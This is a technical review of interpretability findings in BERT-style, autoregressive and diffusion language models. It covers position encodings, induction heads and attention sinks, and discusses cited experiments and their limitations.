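BERT and GPT-2 both learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's vector at the input, so we can compare the position vectors learned through masked and next-token training. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, fitted one linear formula to predict a position from its vector, using positions 1 to 512, and another to predict which of two positions comes later.

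| Position vectors | Average error in position | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed sine and cosine waves | 0.0 | 5.08% |

It is somewhat surprising that GPT-2's position vectors are more accurate than BERT's, since GPT-2 could get position from its causal mask and so needs accurate vectors less. Wang and Chen attribute the difference mainly to the objective. A masked model sees words on both sides of a gap and can often fill it from the nearest ones, so it may only need to know which tokens are close by. BERT's vectors are similar for neighbouring positions but show no clear pattern over long distances.

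RoBERTa makes this explanation less convincing. It shares BERT's attention and masked prediction training, yet its error is less than a fifth of BERT's. Most of the gap between BERT and GPT-2 could therefore come from something other than the masked objective. BERT spent the first stage of its training on texts of 128 tokens, and its position vectors change abruptly at position 128. RoBERTa trained on batches of 8,192 texts, compared with BERT's 256. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with batches of 256, its position vectors looked like BERT's but had no abrupt change at position 128. They conclude that large batches produce clearer position vectors, although their simplified model also trained on shorter texts.

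The regression may also understate what BERT's vectors contain. Each vector has 768 entries, and there are only 512 positions to learn from, so the regression works well only if position follows a simple pattern across a few dimensions. GPT-2's vectors follow such a pattern, but BERT's spread over many more dimensions. A transformer could still distinguish BERT's positions, because the vectors can differ from one another without all 512 lying on a straight line.

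### Rotary encodings

LLaMA, Qwen2.5, LLaDA and Dream all use rotary encodings, which leave the word vectors alone and change the comparison between queries and keys. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns the query at position *t* by an angle *t*θ and the key at position *i* by *i*θ, with a different θ for each pair. For one pair, the contribution to the attention score is

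$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (i-t)\theta\big)$$

where φ is the angle from the query to the key before the rotation. Only the difference *i* − *t* matters. If θ is 10 degrees, a query at position 50 and a key at position 47 end up 30 degrees further apart in one direction, and so do a query at 1,050 and a key at 1,047.

The formula also distinguishes left from right. If φ equals θ, the score peaks at *i* = *t* − 1, so the head favours the previous token. If φ equals −θ, it favours the next one. A causal model can use only the first kind of head, while a bidirectional model can use both. The angle φ also depends on content, so it mixes what a token is with where it is. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) treats this mixture as a flaw and proposes an encoding without it.

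Diffusion training exposes a further limit of rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys but not values. If the input contains only mask tokens, every head averages identical values and gets the same vector back, whatever its attention weights are. A bidirectional model with only rotary encodings would therefore make the same prediction at every position. In normal use, the prompt lets the model distinguish the masks, because a mask two places after "of" can attend to "of" differently from a mask three places after it. BERT doesn't have this problem because its position vectors make the masks different before the first layer.

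### Texts longer than the training window

Causal rotary models usually fail on texts much longer than those they trained on. According to *Jet-Long* (2026), this happens because the slowly turning pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and because attention spreads too thinly over the larger number of tokens. In a version of their experiment with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on code, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the rotary model's perplexity rose sharply beyond its window of 1,024 tokens.

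A causal model can sometimes do without its rotary encodings after training. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed the encodings from trained models and then briefly recalibrated the models. The models kept their abilities within the original context window and could handle longer texts without training on any. Gelberg and colleagues conclude that position encodings speed up training but aren't necessary afterwards. This can't work for LLaDA, because it is bidirectional and would have no position signal without the encodings.

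According to *Mask-Pattern Position Augmentation* (2026), *LongLLaDA* (2025) found that diffusion models keep a stable perplexity beyond their training window, where autoregressive models break down, but reliably retrieve only information close to the text they are generating. The stable perplexity is weak evidence that they can use a long text, because a model that ignored everything except the last few thousand tokens would also have a stable perplexity.

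Bidirectional training may explain part of the stability. When the training sequences are 4,000 tokens long, a token in a causal model attends to keys up to 4,000 places to its left, while a token in a bidirectional model also attends to keys up to 4,000 places to its right. If a pair of dimensions makes a full turn every 6,000 tokens, the causal model's training covers two thirds of the circle. The bidirectional model's training covers the whole circle, so longer distances produce no new angles for that pair. Pairs that turn much more slowly still reach new angles in both models. If this explanation is right, this part of the stability comes from the attention mask rather than the diffusion objective.

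Methods for extending the context window of autoregressive models also work for diffusion models. LongLLaDA slows the rotations, which keeps the angles within the range seen in training, but it predicts that this will stretch the window only two to six times before attention is spread too thinly across tokens. *UltraLLaDA* (2025) adapts the rotary scaling to diffusion models and, with further training, extends LLaDA's window to 128,000 tokens.

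### What a converted model loses

*Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) converts a Qwen-style model with only one architectural change, the switch from causal to bidirectional attention. The rotary encodings stay, so the converted model can still measure distances between tokens, but it loses any position information that came from the causal mask. It must also learn to handle keys to the right of the query, which the original model was never trained to do.

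The causal mask supplies information about position even when a model has rotary encodings. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much a token's absolute position helps to predict attention scores once the distance between the two tokens is known. When they removed the causal mask from three trained models without retraining them, the effect of absolute position fell by about 65% in Llama-3.2-3B, 88% in Mistral-7B and 91% in Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model that became Dream.

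These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the same paper's layer-by-layer averages imply reductions of only 38%, 34% and 79%. For Llama and Qwen, no way of weighting the layers would reconcile the two sets of figures. The explanation also has a gap. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the mask's effect to the softmax, which divides by a sum over more tokens at later positions, but they report measurements of the scores before that division.

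Absolute position explained under 2% of the variation in scores on average. It explained 25% to 31% for the first five tokens, but very little beyond the first 25 tokens. A converted model might therefore lose little in the middle of a long text and more near the beginning.

No one seems to have published a measurement of this loss in a converted model. Ruscio and colleagues list models trained with bidirectional attention as an open question. Switching off the mask in a finished causal model would not isolate the loss, because it also disrupts computations unrelated to position. Developers of converted models have tested other abilities. *BYOD* (2026), for example, checks whether its converted models can fill a gap by copying a word that appears later in the text. That test shows that information flows from right to left, but it does not measure how well the model tracks positions.

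*PreDiff-LM* (2026) avoids part of the problem by keeping the causal mask on the prompt and using bidirectional attention only in the answer. Its rationale is that the network can then process the prompt much as it did before conversion, which would preserve any position information the mask supplied there. Even a fully bidirectional model might use its rotary encodings to recover absolute positions, by measuring each token's distance from the start token. Probing every layer of Qwen2.5 and Dream for position information would show whether it survives conversion.

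## Do masked and diffusion models copy from context with induction heads?

If a story introduces "Ada Pemberly" and later mentions "Ada" again, a GPT-style model will probably predict "Pemberly" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. It copies the surname using attention heads called induction heads, whose query comes from the visible token where the model makes its prediction, here "Ada". A model that fills in masks usually makes its prediction at the mask, where no visible token can supply that query, so the same circuit can't work there. Small diffusion models learn a modified version that copies from both earlier and later text, and masked protein models have similar heads. There is much less evidence for BERT and LLaDA.

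### The circuit in next-token models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. If a text contains the tokens W X A Y and later W X, A is a good guess for the next token.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At A, it adds information about X to the residual stream.
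2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second X from X itself. Its key at A comes from what the previous-token head wrote there, which is also about X. The query and key match, so the second X attends to A.
3. The head copies A into the residual stream at the second X, which raises the probability of A as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions. In a one-layer model, the key at A contains A and perhaps its position, but nothing about X. Olsson and colleagues checked this explanation by letting each head mix the key at position *j* with the one before it:

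$$k'_j = \lambda k_j + (1-\lambda)k_{j-1}$$

Training sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, even one-layer models learned to use context well, and deeper models did so earlier than usual.

The standard test for induction uses a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second copy only by copying from the first. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises the attended token's probability.

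Induction heads also matter for in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier text, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. Early in training, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss, and lowering the loss by one nat makes the correct token 2.7 times as probable.) When the researchers removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

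For large models, the evidence linking induction heads to learning from context is mostly correlational. Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model also matched words across languages, which suggests a wider role, but these are a few selected examples. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that later work attributes the ability to learn a task from a few examples to different heads. A model may therefore not use induction heads to learn from examples in its prompt.

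### What changes at a mask

Suppose the text is W X A Y … W X ? Y, where ? is a mask. LLaDA predicts A at the mask's position. Every mask starts from the same vector, so a query computed from that vector alone contains no information about which word is missing. Before an induction head can find A, another head must copy information about the neighbouring tokens to the mask's position.

The key at A could stay the same as in a next-token model, since it already contains X. With bidirectional attention, a head can also attend one position to the right and write Y at both A and the mask. The induction head can then match the two positions on Y as well as X. I call the head that writes Y a following-token head, to avoid confusion with next-token prediction.

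| | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Where it predicts A | at the second X | at the mask |
| Source of the query | X itself | X and Y, copied from the neighbours |
| Source of the key at A | X, copied from the left | X and Y, copied from the neighbours |
| Can it copy from later text? | no | yes |

The query must come from the neighbours because the objective hides the token at the position where the model makes its prediction, while the following-token head depends on bidirectional attention.

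The masked models with causal attention that Artetxe and colleagues trained could separate the two. In those models, the mask can attend to both neighbours of the gap, but A can't attend to Y. If this account is right, the models should build the query from the gap's neighbours but match A only through X.

### A matched comparison

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) tested whether diffusion training produces such a circuit. It compared next-token and diffusion models with one, two or three layers, 16 attention heads per layer and no MLPs, using three training runs for each type and depth. Both types used the same architecture, web text and training settings. They differed in both objective and attention mask, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes on performance.

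Each test sequence consisted of 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy. For the diffusion models, Catruna and Radoi masked scattered tokens in one copy and left the other intact. Their score was the log probability of each correct token minus its log probability in a sequence without the repetition. A score of zero means that the repetition didn't help.

One-layer models of both types scored close to zero. Two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats when the intact copy came first and 4.07 when it came second, so they copied about equally well from earlier and later text. With three layers, the score for copying from earlier text was 4.47.

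They then varied which of the four tokens on each side of the mask were visible. The next-token model saw no masks and predicted from the left as usual. For two-layer models, the scores were:

| Model | Visible tokens near the target | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | left side | 3.46 |
| Diffusion | left side | 2.23 |
| Diffusion | both sides | 4.39 |

With only the left context visible, the next-token model gained 1.23 nats more from the repetition than the diffusion model did, so the repetition multiplied its probability for the correct token by a factor over three times as large. The diffusion model did better only when it could also use the right context. Its gain with both sides visible was close to the sum of its gains from each side alone, as expected if the two sides provide separate clues.

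None of these models copied random tokens reliably. A gain of 4.13 nats makes the correct token about 62 times as probable, but its starting probability is very low. If the test tokens were drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary of about 50,000, the average log probability without repetition can't be better than chance, so the gain would raise the geometric mean probability of the correct token to at most about 1 in 800. A few very bad predictions can pull that mean down, so the models may have done much better on many of the tokens.

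### Evidence for the two pathways

To study the circuit, Catruna and Radoi removed the normalisation steps from the trained diffusion models. Those steps rescale the residual stream, which makes it hard to separate what each head contributes. After brief further training, the models predicted text about as well as before, but their induction scores changed slightly.

The researchers then replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average over text without repetition. In each model, one previous-token head and one following-token head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. The table gives the range over three training runs at each depth.

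| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Score for copying from earlier text | 3.54–3.88 | 4.51–4.73 |
| Loss without the main previous-token head | 2.07–2.47 | 3.00–3.30 |
| Loss without the main following-token head | 1.62–2.11 | 2.16–3.30 |
| Induction heads in the second layer | 4 | 4–5 |
| Their attention from the mask to the source token | 25–56% | 44–70% |

In several models, the drops in score from the two ablations add up to more than the whole score. Both ablations disrupt the same copying step, so we can't treat these drops as separate shares of the model's ability.

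Prompts in which the two neighbours support different answers give more direct evidence that the models can copy using either neighbour alone. The gap appeared as X ? Y, and the rest of the text contained both X A Q and J B Y, so the left neighbour supported A and the right neighbour supported B. The six models gave A between 0.99 and 1.4 times the probability of B, compared with 8 to 16 times when both neighbours supported A. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the following-token head shifted it towards A.

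The weights support the same explanation. The residual stream is a sum, so the query and key of a second-layer head are also sums, with one part from each earlier component. Their attention score before the softmax can be expanded into

$$q^\top k = \sum_a \sum_b q_a^\top k_b$$

where *a* and *b* run over the token vectors, the position vectors and the outputs of the first-layer heads. In an ordinary induction head, the important term pairs the visible token in the query with the previous-token head's output in the key. In the diffusion models, the largest term used the same first-layer pathway on both sides. An induction head that matched left neighbours, for instance, took both its query and its key from the previous-token head. These terms contributed 2.7 to 8.3 to the score, while every other term contributed less than 2.4. Since the softmax is exponential, 2.7 is enough to multiply a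 position's attention relative to another's by about 15.

When a head attended to the source token, it generally raised that token's probability at the mask. But in the one head that Catruna and Radoi examined over the whole vocabulary, only about one source token in five received a larger boost than every other token.

Describing the circuit with only these two heads is also a simplification, because weaker first-layer heads copied information from two positions away. The score was 0.03 when the text around the source didn't match the text around the gap on either side, 2.28 when one token matched on each side, and 4.29 when two did. Longer matches added almost nothing, so these models effectively compared windows of five tokens.

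This makes the circuit sensitive to masks close to the gap but not to masks elsewhere, even though the models also compute the overall share of masked tokens. When two neighbours on each side stayed visible, the two-layer score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as masking increased to 90%. It fell to about 0.5 when the nearby tokens were masked. When a diffusion model starts an answer from a row of masks, the circuit can therefore help only next to the prompt. Copying a long phrase may have to spread outwards from visible tokens over several denoising steps, but Catruna and Radoi didn't test generation.

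### When the heads form

Both types of model acquired induction abruptly, with scores rising from near zero after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps (0.5 to 1.6 billion tokens). The diffusion models improved earlier than the next-token models, even though they learned from fewer predictions. Their loss counted only masked tokens, which made up about 36% of all tokens on average.

For next-token models, Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing depends on the number of sequences in a batch, *B*, and the length of each sequence, *C*. Their estimate of the number of training tokens needed is

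$$N \approx e^{13.26}B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$$

Model size had no significant effect, and the predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values. For the batches Catruna and Radoi used, with 128 sequences of 512 tokens each, the formula gives about 130 million tokens, or 2,000 steps, but the actual jump came much later. This may be because the learning rate was still increasing during the first 10,000 steps, or because the formula came from models with MLPs and marks the very start of the rise.

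The formula can't explain the gap between the two types of model either, since they used the same *B* and *C*. A diffusion model has more ways to use a repeated phrase, because it can fill a gap in either copy and match the words on either side. But Aoyama and colleagues found that adding repeated word pairs to the training text made induction scores rise more steeply, but not begin rising sooner. The extra ways to use repetition might therefore explain a faster rise in the diffusion models, but probably not an earlier start.

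It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models, because the models tested had at most three layers and no MLPs. The test also used random tokens, so it doesn't show that the circuit drives in-context learning in ordinary text. The results may not apply to DiffusionGemma either, where a position that needs correcting already contains a misleading random word.

### Masked models of proteins

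The clearest evidence from BERT-style training comes from protein language models, which learn to fill in masked amino acids in a protein's sequence. Proteins often contain repeated segments, so copying from elsewhere in the sequence helps the models predict the masked ones.

In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues examined ESM-3, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ESM-C, with 600 million. Both are bidirectional transformers with MLPs. The researchers masked one amino acid in a repeated segment and measured how often the models filled it in correctly:

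| Type of repeat | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences, identical copies | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Natural proteins, identical copies | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Natural proteins, copies with substitutions | 79.0% | 79.7% |

Of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads, 149 were consistently important to the third task. Clustering sorted them into 99 that attend a fixed distance to the left or right, 43 that favour particular amino acids, and 7 induction heads, which attend from the masked position to the matching position in the other copy. In ESM-C, 12 of the 102 important heads were induction heads.

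The logit lens showed that these induction heads, in the middle layers, were the first attention heads or MLPs to favour the correct amino acid. Later MLPs strengthened the prediction. The fixed-distance heads had little direct effect on the output but helped prepare the match. This looks much like the circuit in the small diffusion models, with MLPs added. But Pomerants and colleagues didn't separate the induction heads' queries and keys into left and right pathways, so the details may differ.

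The protein models can also match longer stretches. This is necessary because there are only 20 amino acids, so a particular pair of neighbours appears by chance at about one position in 400, and a random sequence of 200 would contain a false match about 40% of the time. For repeats 20 amino acids long, the induction heads stayed important until about 70% of the other copy had been substituted. For repeats of 10, their importance dropped sharply after 30% to 40%. A model that compared only two neighbours on each side would rarely find an exact match at 70% substitution.

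Behavioural tests on ESM2, an earlier masked model, show the copying step directly. In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) joined a protein segment to a copy of itself and masked one amino acid. ESM2 then predicted the masked amino acid with almost complete certainty. Masking the matching amino acid in the other copy made the prediction uncertain again, while masking a different one did not. When they replaced the matching amino acid with another, ESM2 usually predicted the replacement, even where it was biologically implausible.

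They also set up a conflict similar to the one in the diffusion experiment by replacing the matching amino acid with two new ones, one that followed the matching text on the left and one that preceded the matching text on the right. ESM2 favoured the candidate supported by the longer matching stretch, which was on the right near the segment's left end and on the left near its right end. Both experiments suggest that a bidirectional model can combine evidence from the two sides and give more weight to the longer match.

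Masked training alone doesn't guarantee that a model can copy from context. Kantroo and colleagues also tested two masked protein models that aren't transformers. CARP, which uses convolutions (filters that combine nearby positions), copied confidently only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids. LC-PLM passes information along the sequence through a compressed running state. Its predictions never became certain, even when a unit of five to nine amino acids appeared 32 times, whereas those of a transformer with only 8 million parameters did. The models differ in more than architecture, but attention seems to matter more than the masked objective for exact copying over long distances.

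### In-context learning in BERT-style text models

BERT has heads that could perform the first step of the induction circuit. In 2019, Clark and colleagues described some heads that attend mostly to the previous token and others that attend mostly to the next one. These heads could serve many other purposes, so they don't show that BERT has induction heads.

Larger masked models can learn from examples in a prompt, an ability researchers once associated mainly with GPT-style models. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3. To generate text with DeBERTa, Samuel added three masks and an end marker after the prompt, filled the first mask, and repeated the process for each new token. DeBERTa therefore had visible context only on the left, as did the small diffusion models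 when they copied less well than their next-token counterparts.

The table compares average scores with no examples in the prompt and with several, usually between 4 and 64.

| Tasks | DeBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 65.4 → 69.6 | 55.9 → 60.0 |
| Text completion and pronouns | 70.2 → 75.4 | 65.9 → 66.8 |
| Translation | 1.3 → 15.0 | 3.2 → 24.9 |
| Question answering and common sense | 31.4 → 36.3 | 34.4 → 40.3 |

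(For text completion and pronouns, the GPT-3 figures are averages of the individual task scores, which don't match the averages printed in the paper.)

The improvement from examples in the prompt matters more here than the final score, because a model can do well on a task without learning anything from the prompt. DeBERTa improved about as much as GPT-3 in language understanding, more in text completion, and less in translation. Samuel suspects that DeBERTa's small, mostly English training data limited its gains in translation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because DeBERTa was trained with over three times as much computation and Samuel mostly kept the prompts designed for GPT-3.

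In another test, closer to copying, Samuel hid a random six-digit number in a long collection of essays and asked for it at the end. DeBERTa could find the number in texts much longer than the 512-token sequences it was trained on. It must have retrieved the digits from the context, but the test doesn't show whether it did so by matching neighbouring tokens, as an induction head would.

*Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners* (2022) reports that mT5 outperformed GPT-3 at translation with about half as many parameters. This is weaker evidence about BERT-style models, because only mT5's encoder, which reads the prompt, is bidirectional. Its decoder writes the answer from left to right with causal attention and could contain ordinary induction heads.

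### The missing test in LLaDA and Dream

No one seems to have published a head-by-head induction test for BERT, DeBERTa, LLaDA or Dream. Researchers have identified retrieval heads in large diffusion models, but a head can fetch information from a prompt without matching repeated tokens. The repeated-random-token test would be easy to run on LLaDA. A researcher could mask one token in the second copy, look for heads that attend from the mask to the matching token in the first copy, and then remove those heads and the neighbour heads that feed them.

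In Dream, the result could depend on whether the left neighbour is visible. Because of its one-position shift, Dream predicts the missing token in W X ? Y at the position of X. When X is visible, it can supply the query, and the induction circuit inherited from Qwen2.5 could work unchanged. If X is masked too, that circuit loses its query, and Dream could find A only if it had learned a new way to do so during diffusion training. Comparing the same heads with X visible and with X masked would show whether it did.

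## Which tokens draw surplus attention, and does the model need them?

An induction head can copy only when the current context has appeared earlier in the text. When it hasn't, the head must still distribute its attention, and in LLaMA-3 much of it goes to the first token. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants. BERT and diffusion models also have sinks, but on other tokens, and the sinks in LLaDA and Dream move during generation. Blocking the main sink ruins LLaMA-3.1's performance but barely affects LLaDA's, though this may only be because LLaDA has other sinks it can use instead.

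### Why attention has to go somewhere

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head looks for apostrophes in a text of 100 tokens that contains none. If all the scores are equal, each token gets 1% of the attention, and the head adds the average of 100 irrelevant values to the residual stream. But if one token scores 7 higher than the rest, it gets about 92%, because e⁷ is about 1,100. The size of the head's output can't exceed the weighted sum of the sizes of the values:

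$$\Big\|\sum_j A_{ij} v_j\Big\| \le \sum_j A_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

If the favoured token has a value vector close to zero, the head's output is at most about 8% of the size of an ordinary value vector, so the head contributes very little.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head like this in Gemma 7B, a next-token model. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, which has the smallest value vector. They argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed one word in a prompt, the effect spread much further through Gemma's other positions if the start token was absent.

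The causal mask makes the first token a natural sink, since it is the only token every position can attend to. It can attend only to itself, so its vectors don't depend on the rest of the text. Training can therefore give it a key that matches most queries and a value that adds little.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA-3-8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% had one on random tokens. No head had one when the text was a single token repeated, because LLaMA's rotary encodings leave the vectors of identical tokens identical, so nothing distinguishes the first one from the rest.

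To find the cause, Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters and changed how attention works:

| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights not forced to sum to 1 | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights forced to sum to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Softmax with an extra key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |

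In the last row, the extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, so a sink needs no content. A model doesn't need a sink if its attention weights can sum to less than 1. At 1 billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unnormalised sigmoid cut the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any softmax model must have a sink to solve one particular task, in which the model combines information from the context at a trigger token and outputs zero everywhere else. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights needn't sum to 1, can solve the same task without a sink.

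Even in a causal model, the sink can be a token other than the first. When Gu and colleagues put the same token second or third in every training text, that token became the sink. When they changed the attention mask and trained the model to predict only what followed a five-token prefix, the sink appeared on one of the prefix tokens, but not always the first.

### BERT's separator tokens

Every BERT input has a separator token at the end of each passage, and every position can attend to it. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to these separators. If attention were spread evenly across a 128-token input with two separators, they would together receive 1/64 of it.

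The separators give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. If they were collecting information about the passage, we would expect them to attend widely to its words. Heads with a recognisable function attend to a separator when the function doesn't apply, much like the apostrophe head in Gemma. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators hardly affect BERT's output. Clark and colleagues therefore suggested that attending to a separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing.

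*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that surplus attention also shifts with depth, from the input's first token in the early layers to separators in the middle layers and full stops and commas in the final layers.

Attention sinks form in BERT, so they don't depend on next-token prediction or a causal mask. But the test with small changes shifts attention only slightly and leaves the sink in place, so we can't infer from it what would happen if the separators were unavailable.

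### Sinks that move

Rulli and colleagues looked for sinks in LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, a text-and-image model initialized from LLaDA's weights. In each head, they averaged the attention each token received from all positions and called a token a sink if its average was at least 3 higher than the average for the other tokens. Taken literally, this definition excludes every token, because an average of attention weights can't exceed 1. If they summed the attention instead, a sink would need about four times as much as the average token. Whatever scale they used, the threshold excluded at least 96% of tokens.

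All three models had sinks, but the sinks behaved differently. LLaDA's often stayed in one place for several denoising steps and then vanished, though one lasted a single step. In some of its deep-layer heads, the masked positions attended to one sink and the visible positions to another. Dream's sinks tended to start at the rightmost mask and drift left. MMaDA's mostly stayed where they were, and most of its layers had no clear sink. MMaDA came from LLaDA and shares its bidirectional attention and masked diffusion objective, so those two features aren't enough to make sinks move.

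Rulli and colleagues describe Dream's sinks as positional and LLaDA's as semantic, because LLaDA's form on punctuation, white space and end markers. Their counts make this contrast less clear. Line breaks and mask tokens each accounted for about 37% of LLaDA's sinks, and mask tokens were also the most common sinks in Dream, at 32%. A mask token has no meaning of its own, so a sink on one isn't obviously semantic.

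They attribute Dream's drift to its autoregressive starting weights. This explanation is doubtful, because a next-token model's sink is normally at the left end and doesn't move. A simpler possibility is that the sink follows the rightmost remaining mask, which can only move left as the text fills in. The two models also filled in text in different orders. LLaDA's sinks moved right as it completed its blocks from left to right, while Dream had no blocks. Running both models with the same filling order would separate the effect of the weights from that of the decoding method.

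### Blocking the sinks

Rulli and colleagues then stopped the models from attending to their strongest sinks and tested them on school maths problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval). The table gives the percentage correct, with margins of about 1 point for maths and 2 to 4 points for most of the programming results.

| Sinks blocked | Dream | LLaDA | MMaDA | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
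| Maths: none | 82 | 76 | 54 | 85 |
| Maths: 1 | 79 | 75 | 53 | 2 |
| Maths: 5 | 78 | 73 | 54 | 2 |
| Maths: 10 | 75 | 55 | 37 | 1 |
| Programming: none | 60 | 37 | 16 | 66 |
| Programming: 1 | 64 | 37 | 16 | 0 |
| Programming: 5 | 61 | 39 | 18 | 0 |
| Programming: 10 | 57 | 35 | 9 | 0 |

The contrast with LLaMA is far too large to be chance, although the paper overstates it slightly. It reports that blocking one sink lowers performance by less than 1% in every diffusion model, but Dream's maths score fell by 3 points.

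Rulli and colleagues used different procedures to block sinks in the two kinds of model. For the diffusion models, they found the sinks at one denoising step and blocked those positions at the next. If a sink had moved in between, they blocked a token that was no longer a sink. For LLaMA, they chose the sink from the attention of the last token alone. LLaMA's sink stays in the same position, so they would nearly always have blocked it.

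Diffusion models may also have spare sinks. When LLaDA can't attend to one line break, it can use another, or a mask token. LLaMA relies on a single token, so blocking it probably pushes the attention onto ordinary words. LLaDA's maths score fell from 76 to 55 when ten sinks were blocked, which would fit this explanation, but blocking ten tokens may also hide information the model needs. A comparison with ten randomly chosen tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

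Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may also be robust because they fill in only their most confident predictions at each step. If blocking a sink lowers the model's confidence at some positions, the model can fill them in later, whereas LLaMA must choose the next token immediately. If so, the robustness would come partly from the decoding method and should shrink if LLaDA had to fill positions in a fixed order.

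Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, also argue that diffusion models can do without many of their sinks. They tracked the sinks' average position during generation and found that it varied orders of magnitude more in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They then used the sinks to decide which weights to prune (set to zero).

Wanda, a standard pruning method, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations it acts on. Myrzakhan and colleagues reduced the activations at sink positions before computing this score, so Wanda became more likely to remove weights that mattered mainly for sinks. The change raised LLaDA's average over eight benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.2 with half of its weights removed, and from 30.0 to 30.9 with three quarters removed. With SparseGPT, another pruning method, the change made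 almost no difference to LLaDA.

We can learn little from these results about whether the model needs its sinks, because the method removes weights and leaves the sink tokens available. The method also averages each position's sink score over the denoising steps, so it discounts a permanent sink more than a brief one, although the paper argues that the unstable sinks are dispensable. Without the same test on LLaMA, we can't tell whether the small gains are specific to diffusion models.

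### Attention floating and retrieved passages

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* that the moving sinks help diffusion models use information in the prompt. They call this pattern attention floating.

Their absorption rate for a layer is the share of all attention that goes to its sinks:

$$\text{Absorb}(S,\ell) = \sum_{j \in S} A_j^{\ell} \times 100\%$$

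Here *S* is the set of sinks and *A* is the attention that token *j* receives in layer ℓ, averaged over heads and positions. The rate was much higher in Llama and Qwen than in LLaDA and Dream. In Llama and Qwen, *S* contained only the start token. Line breaks made up 61% of the floating tokens, end-of-text markers 29%, and masks only 2%. Rulli and colleagues found a far higher share of masks, perhaps because their texts contained more of them.

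Dai and colleagues also asked whether these tokens score so highly because of the sizes of the query and key vectors or the angle between them. In the middle layers of the diffusion models, the floating tokens' vectors were both larger and better aligned than those of other tokens. After about layer 20, their vectors were smaller than those of other tokens, and only the angle raised their scores. Gu and colleagues had found the same combination in LLaMA-3, where the first token's key is small but closely aligned with the queries. Diffusion and next-token models therefore seem to produce sinks in much the same way in deep layers.

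Retrieval heads attend strongly to the relevant fact in a long prompt while the model writes its answer. Dai and colleagues found them mainly in the middle and deep layers of the diffusion models. They conclude that shallow layers use floating tokens to organise the text and deep layers attend more to content. But they mapped the heads only in diffusion models, so their results don't show whether this arrangement is unique to diffusion. A high retrieval score also doesn't show that the answer depends on a head, because the score measures only where the head attends.

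The main evidence for an advantage comes from five question-answering tasks, with and without retrieved passages in the prompt. The scores are averages of accuracy and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | Without passages | With passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 28.1 | 37.7 | 9.6 |
| Dream | 26.2 | 39.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA | 22.5 | 48.2 | 25.7 |

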